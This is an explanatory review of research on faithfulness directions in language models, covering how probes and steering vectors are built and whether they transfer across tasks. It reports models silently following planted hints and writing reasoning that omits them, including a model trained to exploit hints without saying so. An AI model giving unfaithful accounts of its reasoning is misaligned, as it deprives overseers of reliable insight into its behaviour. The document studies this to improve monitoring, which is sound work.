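# Do faithfulness directions learned on one task transfer to fact-checking and ethical reasoning?

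## What is a faithfulness direction, and how is one found?

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought, or justify its answer afterwards, called a self-explanation. Both read like accounts of how the model reached its answer, but either account can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A faithfulness direction is a vector in the model's internal activations along which faithful and unfaithful outputs differ. Researchers compute it from examples of both kinds, then use it to detect unfaithful explanations or to push the model towards faithful ones.

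Published faithfulness directions come from narrow tasks, mostly multiple-choice exam questions. People want to rely on a model's reasoning for wider uses, such as checking a factual claim or weighing a moral question. Whether a direction transfers to those uses depends partly on what it represents, which is less obvious than you would expect from the name.

The usual definition of faithfulness goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, restate it as a match between the reasoning a model writes out and the computation behind its answer. Under this definition, an explanation can be persuasive, or accompany a correct answer, and still be unfaithful. The definition is hard to apply because the computation is arithmetic on long lists of numbers and the explanation is English prose,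 so nobody can compare them directly. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite this mismatch and the size of the models as reasons why researchers have to use proxies for faithfulness.

### A cue that changes the answer

The most common proxy for faithfulness involves asking a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a cue, which is a hint in the prompt that points to one of the options. If the answer moves to the cued option, the cue probably caused the change, and the researcher can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues say in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that this design is popular because faithfulness is difficult to measure in full.

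Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, show a real pair of such runs, in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answers an algebra word problem. Without a hint, the model works through the problem and answers E, which is wrong. With a hint towards B, the right option, it writes a derivation that is coherent at every step and arrives at B, but never mentions the hint. Someone who saw only the second run could not tell it from genuine problem-solving.

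A single switch like this is good evidence but not proof, because the model sampled its answers with some randomness and could have chosen B by chance. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model always take the most probable next word. They also point their cues at wrong options, so a model that follows one loses accuracy. Their four cues are an appeal to a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about gaming the grader and an unethical insider tip. The professor cue is common in earlier work. In *Inference Time Compute More Faithful*, it reads "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D".

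Cue acknowledgment means that the chain of thought mentions the cue. Hidden cue use means that the model picks the cued answer without mentioning the cue. Hidden use was common in the reasoning models of early 2025. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both rates were lower on harder questions. *Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought as Nudged Reasoning* hypothesizes that sentences in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach an answer, and that a sentence about the hint may not help. If so, a model could leave out the hint without anything like concealment.

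### Truth, belief, cause and mention

Faithfulness, honesty and truth are different properties, and a direction that tracks one need not track the others. Honesty means asserting what one believes. A person who sincerely holds an opinion but is mistaken about where it came from can be honest and still give an unfaithful explanation. The same can happen with a model, provided "belief" has some workable meaning, such as the answer that its activations mark as correct. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* gives evidence for such a mark in three model families. It describes a "correctness direction", readable just after each answer option, that represents how correct the option is. Pushing the activations along this direction made the models invent reasoning for whichever option the experimenters had picked.

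The invented cases below all use the same exam question, whose correct answer is B, with a professor's opinion added to the prompt. Each case has exactly one of the four properties.

| Case | The answer is true | The model believes it | The explanation names the real cause | The explanation mentions the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor favours B. The model's own working points to C, but it defers to the professor, answers B and writes an invented derivation. | Yes | No | No | No |
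| The professor favours D. The cue convinces the model, which answers D and writes an invented derivation. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The professor favours D. The model cannot solve the problem, picks A at random and writes that it is guessing. | No | No | Yes | No |
| The professor favours A. The model picks A out of a habit of choosing the first option, and writes that it followed the professor. | No | No | No | Yes |

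The second row is the honest but unfaithful case.

The same separations appear in real data, though less cleanly. FaithCoT-Bench is a collection of reasoning traces from four models, with human judgements of whether each trace is faithful. In the 1,303 traces that Angdembay and colleagues use, 107 have a correct answer and unfaithful reasoning, and 281 have a wrong answer and faithful reasoning. Correctness and faithfulness therefore differ in about 30% of the traces, but they are far from independent. Traces with wrong answers make up 39% of the set and 69% of the unfaithful traces, so a direction fitted to the faithfulness labels could do fairly well by tracking wrong answers.

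Singhal and Kumar describe an extreme case of a true answer with a hidden cause in *Believe it or Not*. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to exploit hints without saying so. Its accuracy is 98% with hints and 38% without, and its chain of thought never mentions a hint.

The difference between naming the cause of an answer and mentioning the cue matters most for what follows, because experimenters usually label mention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that not mentioning a hint is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that the mention test flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other metrics. Giving the models more room to write raised the rate of mention to as much as 90% in some settings, so part of the apparent unfaithfulness was due to brevity. Zaman and Srivastava also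 found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing the written reasoning steps that lead to it.

Models also sometimes mention a cue that did not affect their answer. Nguyen and colleagues keep questions in their set whether or not the cue changed the answer, so some of the acknowledgments they count may be of this kind. They use acknowledgment as their working measure and say that it does not establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A direction built from their labels is, strictly speaking, a direction for mentioning a planted cue, which ordinary factual claims and moral dilemmas do not contain.

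### The residual stream and two ways to find a direction

Current language models are transformers, which process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of some thousands of numbers for each one. The model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + f(h(this layer))

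Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. A feature of the text can therefore appear as a larger or smaller shift along a fixed direction. Researchers who look for a faithfulness direction assume that faithfulness, or something close to it, appears in this way.

To look for one, a researcher collects outputs, labels each as faithful or unfaithful and records the activations at some layer while the model processes them. The simplest construction is the difference of means:

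v = mean(faithful) − mean(unfaithful)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the faithful examples averaged (3, 1) while the unfaithful ones averaged (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, −1), the direction from the unfaithful average to the faithful one. Real activations have more entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

The other usual construction is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. In its logistic form it estimates

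P(faithful) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weights w and the offset b to fit the labels. The weight vector w is itself a direction in activation space, generally not the same one as v. If the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, described by a covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has w proportional to Σ⁻¹v. In words, the probe starts from the difference of means and then discounts the parts of it that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. This can make it a better detector. It also gives the probe more freedom to latch on to accidents of the training set. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments the activations had more dimensions than there were training examples, and every probe separated its training data perfectly, which says nothing about how it would do on fresh data.

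With both constructions, what the direction represents depends on the labels and on how the activations are recorded. In an exploratory blog post, *Analysing CoT alignment in thinking LLMs*, the author gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model hints such as "an expert thinks that the answer is X" and computed mean activations from about 50 examples of each kind. For the faithful examples, he used activations from either side of the first mention of the hint. The resulting vector worked as hoped on a handful of test prompts, but it could just as easily represent discussion of the expert as faithfulness. The author also wonders whether it fitted the wording of the prompts more than the concept.

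### Reading and steering

Researchers use a finished direction in two ways. Reading means projecting a new activation h onto it,

score(h) = h · v / |v|

and treating a high score as a sign of faithfulness. In the two-number example, a new activation of (3, 2) has a dot product with v of 4. The point midway between the two class averages has 2.5, so a simple threshold there would call the new example faithful.

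Steering means changing the activation while the model is writing:

h → h + αv

The coefficient α sets the steering strength. Nguyen and colleagues first scale v to length 1, then add it, multiplied by α, at every token the model generates, at a single chosen layer, with α at 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Too large an α can undo the benefit. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports an example, although it uses "faithfulness" to mean sticking to the task and the document supplied, not explaining oneself accurately. Steering Gemma-3-27B along a direction for that property raised the rate from 76% to 93% on 100 test items, but in a separate sweep on a smaller set, the benefit collapsed at roughly twice the best coefficient.

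Reports of how well reading works often use AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the score contains information but tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across tasks.

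F1 applies after someone has fixed a threshold and turned scores into verdicts. Precision is the share of flagged examples that deserve the flag, recall is the share of deserving examples that get one, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common the positive class is, so an F1 score means little without the base rate. A detector that flags every explanation as unfaithful has an F1 of 0.67 when half of them are unfaithful and 0.89 when 80% are, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

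AUROC can also show how much of a probe's score a confound could explain. On FaithCoT-Bench, Angdembay and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical detector given only whether the answer is wrong would score 0.70. A faithfulness probe with the same score on similar data may be detecting only correctness.

### The activation editing of 2024

Ley and colleagues made an early attempt to build and use a faithfulness direction. They borrowed the technique from earlier work on a separate problem, steering models towards truthful answers. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on algebra problems, logic puzzles and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

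Ley and colleagues based their labels on an "early answering" test rather than on cues. They showed the model growing portions of its own chain of thought and tracked how probable its final answer became. With the problem "what is 5!", the model might fail to answer 120 after the first written step but succeed after all three. The reasoning then seems to contribute to the answer, so it gets a high score. If the model is already sure of its answer before reading any of the steps, the score is low. Ley and colleagues split these continuous scores at the median, labeling the upper half faithful and the lower half unfaithful.

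They then trained a logistic probe on each attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, rather than on the residual stream as a whole. Probes on some heads predicted the label much better than others. Ley and colleagues selected the best 2, 4 or 8 heads. While the model was answering, they shifted each selected head's output along its probe's weight vector, with strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

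Editing barely worked. Without it, the model scored 0.627 for faithfulness on the algebra problems and 0.232 on TruthfulQA. No combination of heads and strength improved both faithfulness and accuracy across the two datasets, and editing typically raised faithfulness slightly while lowering accuracy. Even with the method refitted to each dataset, the best heads, number of heads and strength differed between them, which is a small negative result about generality.

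This is doubtful evidence about faithfulness directions because the labels were unreliable. A model that can answer a question without written reasoning gets a low score even if its explanation is accurate, and Ley and colleagues note that GPT-4 scores low on TruthfulQA "by definition" for this reason. The median split is another problem. If each dataset had its own threshold and the medians were close to the averages, a trace scoring 0.4 would be labelled unfaithful on the algebra problems but faithful on TruthfulQA. Angdembay and colleagues later compared human judgements with a closely related test, which deletes single steps instead of cutting the reasoning short. Its AUROC was 0.349, meaning that traces humans called unfaithful tended to score as *more* faithful. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can still reach the answer when a step is missing, whereas the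 answer depends closely on the text when the reasoning is a rationalisation. The 2024 probes may have found heads that track this dependence, in which case there would be no particular reason to expect steering them to make explanations more accurate.

### Directions from planted cues

Researchers got better results once they built directions from cued questions. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) studied "thinking" models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering. They report that faithfulness is "to some extent" a linear direction in the middle-to-late layers, because both probing and steering worked. Their steering achieved monitorability recovery rates of up to 46%, with collateral effects below 5%. Directions built from text that the model had not generated itself ("off-policy") did about as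 well as directions built from its own outputs, which is useful because examples of a model silently following a hint can be slow to collect.

Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines it as whether an outside monitor can recover a specific property of the model's behaviour from the chain of thought. When a question includes a hint, that property is the hint's influence, and a monitor can recover it if the chain of thought discloses it, even if the rest of the reasoning is inaccurate.

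Nguyen and colleagues calculate the recovery rate only over traces that were unfaithful before steering, and they report traces that got worse separately as collateral effects. If 100 of 200 traces hide the cue, a 46% recovery rate means that 46 of those 100 reveal it after steering. If 5 of the other 100 stopped mentioning it, the overall rate of mention would rise from 50% to 70.5%. That 20.5-point rise is large, but it is less than half of what a reader would expect after mistaking 46% for the overall increase. The reported figure is also "up to" 46%, so this example uses the best case.

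Nguyen and colleagues tested more fully how well a probe can detect cue acknowledgment in the residual stream on the task it was trained for. They fitted a probe at each layer of three open models (Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B) and kept the layer that did best on the test questions.

| Question set | Test AUROC of the best layer, across models and cues |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.71 to 0.98 |
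| BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks) | 0.62 to 0.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 0.61 to 0.70 |

The highest AUROCs are impressive, but those on GPQA are only modestly above chance. All of these numbers are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best layer by its test score favors layers that did well by luck. The choice of layer was erratic on GPQA. For Gemma-3 4B, the best layer was the 3rd with the professor cue and the 33rd with the grader cue. This doesn't fit well with a single direction in the middle-to-late layers, but it isn't strong evidence against one, because with AUROCs this low and so few examples, the best layer could be close to arbitrary. So even before the task changes, the direction is much weaker in some settings than in others.

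An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee effective steering. A probe can detect information in the activations that the model never uses, and adding more of that information would change nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship across the four GPQA cues, in any of the three models, between how accurately a probe detected acknowledgment and how much steering increased it. Transfer, which means applying a direction built on one task to another without refitting, therefore has to pass two separate tests: whether the direction still detects unfaithful explanations on the new task, and whether adding it still changes what the model writes.

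## Can a direction learned on one task detect unfaithful explanations on another?

A direction learned on one task can sometimes detect unfaithful explanations on another, but only weakly and unreliably. The most direct evidence comes from *NeuroFaith*, in which Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) built a faithfulness direction for each of three tasks: answering two-step factual questions, sorting news articles by topic, and sorting contract clauses. They applied the question-answering direction to both sorting tasks, and the news direction to the contracts. On their largest model, two of these three transfers had some success, but the transfer from questions to contracts failed badly. The successes are hard to interpret because whether they beat a detector that always gives the same verdict depends on which version of F1 the paper reports.

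### How NeuroFaith scores an explanation

NeuroFaith scores the self-explanations of one model with the help of another, Qwen3-32B, which lists the concepts that each explanation gives as reasons. Bhan and colleagues then look inside the first model to check whether each of those concepts mattered while it was answering. The score is

F = (named concepts that mattered) / (all named concepts)

so an explanation that names four concepts, three of which mattered, gets 0.75.

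This score drops when an explanation names something irrelevant, but not when it leaves something out. If a model follows a professor's hint but cites only other concepts that also had some influence, its explanation would score 1. Nguyen and colleagues would count the same omission as a failure, because they label each output by whether it mentions the cue. So transfer between NeuroFaith's tasks is only weak evidence about whether directions built from planted cues transfer.

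The test for whether a concept mattered also differs between tasks. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman, and from Bergman to Sweden. If the explanation names Bergman, the researchers check whether the activations at the film's title represent him in any of seven early-to-middle layers. They use Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe it in words. The explanation scores 1 if any description mentions Bergman, and 0 otherwise.

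Finding Bergman there shows that the model represented him, but doesn't show that it used him to reach "Sweden". Also, when the Gemma models answered correctly, the right intermediate fact was readable only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may take shortcuts, such as associating the film directly with the country. That's plausible, but Patchscopes may also fail to decode facts that are present, so some faithful explanations may be mislabeled.

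The sorting tasks get a causal test. AG News contains news articles about world affairs, sport, business, or science and technology. Ledgar contains contract provisions, and the model sorts them into amendments, survival, terminations and terms. For each concept on a fixed list, such as "financial markets" or "notice periods", Bhan and colleagues compute a difference-of-means vector between texts with the concept and texts without it. While the model classifies a text, they subtract a fraction λ of this vector from the residual stream, raise λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and fit a straight line to the probability of the model's answer:

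p(answer) = β₀ + β₁λ

A concept counts as irrelevant if its slope β₁ isn't significant at the 1% level. Removing a concept that supported the answer should make that answer less probable, so β₁ should be negative. The paper's formula instead uses β₁ as the importance score and counts the concepts where it is positive. This is probably an error in the write-up, but if the code does the same, the labels favor explanations that name concepts that worked against the answer.

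### Detection on the same task and on a new one

To build the direction, the researchers feed the model the question, its answer and its explanation, and record the activation at the last token in every layer. They then subtract the mean activation for unfaithful explanations from the mean for faithful ones. For the sorting tasks, they keep only explanations that scored exactly 0 or 1, and they average the vectors over the answer categories so that the direction doesn't merely separate sport from business. They classify each new explanation by majority vote across the layers after the fifth.

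On the training task, this gave F1 scores from 61.1% to 74.5%, depending on the model and dataset. The transfer results for three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model are below.

| Direction built on → applied to | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions → AG News | 52.2% | 47.2% | 61.3% |
| Two-hop questions → Ledgar | 56.1% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| AG News → Ledgar | 45.3% | 42.2% | 63.1% |

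Bhan and colleagues count the two results above 60% as proper detection and say that the effect does not appear on the smaller models. However, transfer from two-hop questions to Ledgar gets steadily worse as the model grows, which counts against the idea that a shared direction emerges with scale. The average of all nine scores is 49.3%, so the case for transfer rests on two scores from one column, chosen after seeing the whole table. The table also has no transfers in the opposite direction, such as from Ledgar to two-hop questions, which could give quite different results.

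### What an F1 of 61% to 63% is worth

When half the explanations are faithful, a detector that calls all of them faithful has an F1 of 0.67. Ordinary F1 measures performance on one class, here the faithful explanations. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for both classes. The detector never identifies an unfaithful explanation, so it scores 0 on that class and its macro-averaged F1 is 0.333.

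| Detector, on balanced classes | F1 for the faithful class | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "faithful" | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "unfaithful" | 0% | 33.3% |

Bhan and colleagues don't specify which F1 they use or what share of the test explanations were faithful, and how well the probe transfers depends on both. If the classes were balanced, a macro-averaged F1 of 61% to 63% is a modest success, about what a detector would score if it had the same accuracy and made both kinds of error equally often. If the scores are ordinary F1, both transfers do worse than a detector that ignores its input. The probe's outputs could still contain information, since a detector with high precision and low recall can also score in the low sixties, but F1 alone would not show it.

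Unbalanced classes could make the comparison worse. Gemma-2-27B's explanations on AG News had an average faithfulness of about 74%. If three quarters of the explanations in the test set were faithful, always answering "faithful" would give an ordinary F1 of 86%, far above the 61.3% for transfer and above every same-task result in the paper. The researchers seem unlikely to have presented such scores as reliable detection, so they more likely used macro-averaged F1 or a balanced test set, but this is a guess. Reporting AUROC would have avoided the problem.

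The 36.1% for transfer from two-hop questions to Ledgar is also ambiguous, because the threshold may have been wrong for Ledgar. With the threshold of 2.5 from the earlier two-number example, if every explanation on a new task scored between 5 and 8, the detector would call them all faithful, even if every faithful explanation scored higher than every unfaithful one. Its macro-averaged F1 on balanced classes would then be 33.3%. A few labelled examples from the new task would be enough to reset the threshold.

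The other possibility is that the ranking reversed, so that explanations with higher scores tend to be *less* faithful. Someone who used the two-hop direction to audit contract work would then trust the wrong explanations. Changing the threshold cannot fix a reversed ranking, and the ranking should not reverse if the tasks share one faithfulness property. The geometry of the directions gives some support for a reversal.

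### Do the directions point the same way?

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Bhan and colleagues compared their three faithfulness directions with each other, and with directions for hallucination and deception from earlier work by other groups. The values for Gemma-2-27B are:

| | AG News | Ledgar | Two-hop questions |
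|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgar | 0.49 | | |
| Two-hop questions | 0.28 | −0.37 | |
| Hallucination | −0.32 | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| Deception | −0.19 | 0.21 | −0.20 |

They interpret the positive cosines between tasks as a sign of a shared representation of faithfulness. These cosines are larger than chance would produce, since two random vectors with 4,000 entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But each number in the table is the maximum over the layers where detection worked (apparently the largest in absolute value, since some entries are negative), so it overstates the typical alignment. Even at a cosine of 0.49, only about a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

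The −0.37 is harder to square with a single property. Suppose each task's direction is the sum of a shared faithfulness part s and a task-specific part t that is perpendicular to s. Then for tasks A and B,

v_A · v_B = |s|² + t_A · t_B

If the task-specific parts are unrelated, the last term is close to zero and every pair of tasks has a positive cosine. A negative cosine requires the task-specific parts to oppose each other by more than the shared part contributes, so this pair could still have a shared component at that layer.

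The AG News direction can resemble both of the others even though they oppose each other. On a compass, north has a positive cosine with both north-west and east-north-east, and those two have a cosine of −0.38 with each other. The maxima here also come from different layers (22, 43 and 18), so they don't describe the same three vectors. Similarity between some pairs of tasks therefore doesn't establish that all three have something in common.

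The three faithfulness directions relate more consistently to the hallucination direction than to one another. This makes sense for two-hop questions, where an explanation often fails the test by naming the wrong person. In steering experiments on that task, subtracting the hallucination vector also made 8.5% to 10.0% of the unfaithful explanations faithful, compared with 8.7% to 11.1% for adding the faithfulness vector. Much of what the two-hop direction captures could therefore be a tendency not to make up facts. The results for deception are less consistent, since the Ledgar direction leans towards deception while the other two lean away from it.

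The cosine between two vectors can also be a poor guide to how well probes detect unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues built two sets of unfaithful maths solutions. In one, the model changed a wrong answer to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In the other, the researchers told it to justify an answer they supplied. The difference-of-means vectors for the two sets had an average cosine of 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. But when the researchers tested a probe from each set on wrong answers that humans had labelled for faithfulness, the mean AUROC across layers was 0.616 for the hint set and 0.431 for the instructed set. The hint set's vector was not significantly aligned with the vector from the human labels (cosine −0.11). A probe reweights the difference of means, so it can use weaker features that barely affect the cosine between the raw vectors.

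### Probes on chains of thought

The 0.616 result is itself a fairly demanding case of transfer, because the probe was trained on hinted maths and tested against human judgements on logic, algebra, biomedical questions and common misconceptions. Angdembay and colleagues also trained a probe on the questions alone, without the chain of thought, and it did not transfer (0.413), so the original probe was probably not just recognising difficult questions.

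The success was narrow, however. On correct answers the hint probe reached 0.555, which is indistinguishable from chance at this sample size. For Qwen-2.5-7B the probe scored 0.484 on wrong answers and 0.425 on correct ones. Qwen did show a small effect when the hinted examples came from logic puzzles (0.553 on wrong answers), but Llama's probe from the same source didn't transfer. If the useful training task changes from model to model, picking one in advance for a target with no labels would be risky.

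Probes transferred better when only the subject changed. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on human-labelled wrong answers in three of the four subjects and tested it on the fourth. For Llama, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.67 on fresh examples when the training data included all subjects. Probes trained on wrong answers and tested on correct ones, or the reverse, did little better than chance, with mean AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57 across the two models. The samples are small (144 wrong-answer traces for Llama), so these tests could have missed a weak shared signal. Still, a direction that transfers between subjects such as algebra and biology, but not between wrong and correct answers, doesn't look like a general detector of unfaithfulness.

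Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran all twelve transfers between the same four subjects in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They report that a plain probe on the last token kept 85% of its same-subject AUROC on average. This percentage greatly overstates how well the probe transferred, because a detector at chance still has an AUROC of 0.5. On Qwen3-4B, the probe averaged about 0.63 on its own subjects, so chance performance would count as keeping 79%, and keeping 85% gives an AUROC of only about 0.54.

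Wang and colleagues' own method, VERITAS, did better. It measures how strongly activations at different layers and stages of the reasoning point towards particular words, and feeds several hundred of these measurements to a linear classifier. On a new subject, it kept 86% to 87% of its same-subject AUROC of about 0.76, or roughly 0.66. This is real transfer, but the classifier combines too many features to count as one direction in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues also report that keeping the same words and refitting the classifier on the new subject preserves nearly all of the performance, but refitting requires labels from that subject, which transfer is meant to make unnecessary.

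Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the chains of thought used in VERITAS, and Wang and colleagues fed the finished texts to Qwen3 or Llama to obtain activations. So for most of the traces, the activations come from a model that read the reasoning but didn't write it. A classifier trained on them can learn what unfaithful reasoning looks like in the text, as a human annotator does, but it has no access to what the writing model left out.

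Small transfer effects may also be unstable. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness detectors on maths, commonsense questions and a set of hard reasoning tasks. All the existing detectors showed gaps of at least 0.15 AUROC under changes such as a new domain, model or language. Their own detector, also called SIFT, tracks hidden states across layers and reasoning steps. In repeated runs, differences in random seed accounted for more than 80% of the disagreement between verdicts. A single transfer score slightly above chance, like most of those reported earlier, needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

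None of these experiments applied a faithfulness direction to fact-checking or ethical reasoning. The closest task to fact-checking is TruthfulQA, the source of the misconception questions, but there the model answers questions instead of judging someone else's claims. AG News is less similar, because the model classifies articles by topic and doesn't judge whether they are true. None of the tasks resembles a moral dilemma. A direct test may exist elsewhere in the literature, but these results are only indirect evidence about either use.

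### Training for faithfulness instead

Retraining a model can also test whether faithfulness learned on one task carries over to another. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and classifying news articles by topic (AG News). For each text, they found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then trained the model to explain its answer using that word, and counted an explanation as faithful if editing the text based on it changed the answer.

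Some of the benefit did carry over for explanations that only name the important word. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on sentiment raised faithfulness by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AG News. Training directly on those tasks raised it by 0.122 and 0.096, so the model got roughly half the benefit without training on the new task. It also adapted its vocabulary, citing words such as "hate" for sentiment and "Iraq" or "Google" for news, which suggests it had learned more than a list of emotional words.

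When the explanation was an edited sentence, the gains mostly did not transfer to new tasks. Doi and colleagues did find transfer between forms of explanation on the same task, so a model trained to list important words also got better at deleting or replacing them. This transfer is more encouraging than most of the results with directions, but retraining adjusts a very large number of weights, so the model could have learned a general way to find influential words without any single direction that separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

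## Does steering with a faithfulness direction work beyond the setting it was built in?

A steering vector can work beyond the setting it was built in, but mostly in settings where steering works well anyway. The main evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who took vectors built on one kind of cue or question set and applied them to another. In the largest of their three models, a vector built in a different setting raised cue acknowledgment about as much as one built in the setting being tested. In the two smaller models, steering had little effect wherever the vector was built.

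These results combine two properties, efficacy and transfer. Efficacy is whether steering changes anything in a given setting, even with a vector built there. Transfer is whether a vector built elsewhere works as well as the local one. For example, a vector that adds 1 point of acknowledgment in the setting it was built in and in every other setting transfers perfectly, but its effect is too small to be useful.

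All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions with a planted cue, so they are indirect evidence about fact-checking and ethical reasoning. MMLU includes some moral questions, though.

### How the experiment measures a change

Nguyen and colleagues compared all four cues on GPQA, the graduate science questions, but used only the professor cue to compare GPQA, MMLU and BBH. Each set started with 448 or 500 questions. The researchers dropped questions on which the model looped or wrote nonsense, then used about two thirds of the remaining questions to build the vector and the rest to test it. Most comparisons had roughly 130 to 160 test questions.

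The researchers built vectors in four ways. The contrastive vector is a difference of means between the model's own responses that mention the cue and those that don't. The synthetic vector applies the same subtraction to template responses that the model reads rather than writes. For the other two, they started with a small vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made certain target texts more probable. The target texts acknowledge the cue in the prompt in the "specific" version and refer to no particular cue in the "generic" version.

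The model answers every test question once without steering and once with it. A trace counts as converted if it mentions the cue only after steering, and as regressed if it mentions the cue only before. The measure is

Δack = (converted − regressed) / all traces

On 160 MMLU test questions, steering Gemma-3 12B with the contrastive vector caused about 46 traces (29%) to gain a mention and about 5 (3%) to lose one, a net gain of 26 percentage points.

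### Where steering works at all

Only Gemma-3 12B responded reliably. Its results with contrastive vectors, each built and tested in the same setting, are below.

| Question set and cue | Converted | Regressed | Δack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professor | 0.29 | 0.03 | +0.26 |
| BBH, professor | 0.13 | 0.03 | +0.10 |
| GPQA, professor | 0.22 | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| GPQA, metadata | 0.19 | 0.15 | +0.04 |
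| GPQA, grader | 0.15 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| GPQA, insider tip | 0.28 | 0.09 | +0.18 |

Pooled over the four GPQA cues, the gain is +0.07. More than half of that comes from the insider tip, and the other three cues average a little under +0.04. The 90% interval for the professor cue on GPQA runs from about −0.03 to +0.15, which is compatible with no effect. It is therefore fair to say that steering works on Gemma-3 12B for MMLU, BBH and the insider tip on GPQA, but this overstates the evidence for the other results.

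On the two smaller models, the GPQA effects range from −0.07 to +0.06 and roughly cancel out. Even so, between 14% and 26% of the traces, depending on the model and cue, switched between mentioning the cue and not mentioning it. The runs used no random sampling, so the added vector probably disturbed the text enough to cause these switches, without consistently making mentions more or less common.

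The MMLU result doesn't look like this kind of scrambling. Before steering, Gemma-3 12B mentioned the cue in 62% of its MMLU traces, so random switching should have removed more mentions than it added. Instead, traces that gained a mention outnumbered those that lost one by about nine to one.

A recovery rate would overstate the benefit of steering here because it leaves out regressions. On GPQA with the professor cue, 55% of traces mentioned the cue before steering. Steering added a mention to 22% of all traces, or about half of those that lacked one. That recovery rate is slightly higher than the best in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, but steering also removed the mention from about 29% of the traces that had one, so the net gain was only 6 points.

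Steering in general often makes some outputs worse. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended.

### A vector from elsewhere works about as well

To measure transfer, Nguyen and colleagues applied each setting's vector in every other setting. This gives 12 transfers per model for the four cues and 6 for the three question sets. For each transfer from setting A to setting E, they compared the effect with that of A's vector on A and that of E's vector on E.

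| Correlation of the transfer effect with | Across cues | Across question sets |
|---|---|---|
| the effect of E's own vector on E | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| the effect of A's own vector on A | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The effect of a transferred vector therefore depends on the setting where it is applied. How well it works in the setting where it was built predicts almost nothing. If this pattern holds, the GPQA vector should work well on MMLU despite its weak effect on GPQA, and the MMLU vector should work poorly on GPQA despite its +0.26 on MMLU.

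A vector built from all three question sets raised acknowledgment by 0.15 on the combined test questions. Using the matching vector for each set would give an average of about 0.14, so tailoring the vector to the questions gained nothing. Similarly, a vector built from all four GPQA cues scored +0.08, compared with +0.07 for the four separate vectors.

The correlations make this result look more precise than it is. They pool all three models, and most of the effects in the smaller models are close to zero. MMLU on Gemma-3 12B is also far from the other settings, so the two transfers into it probably account for much of the 0.97 correlation.

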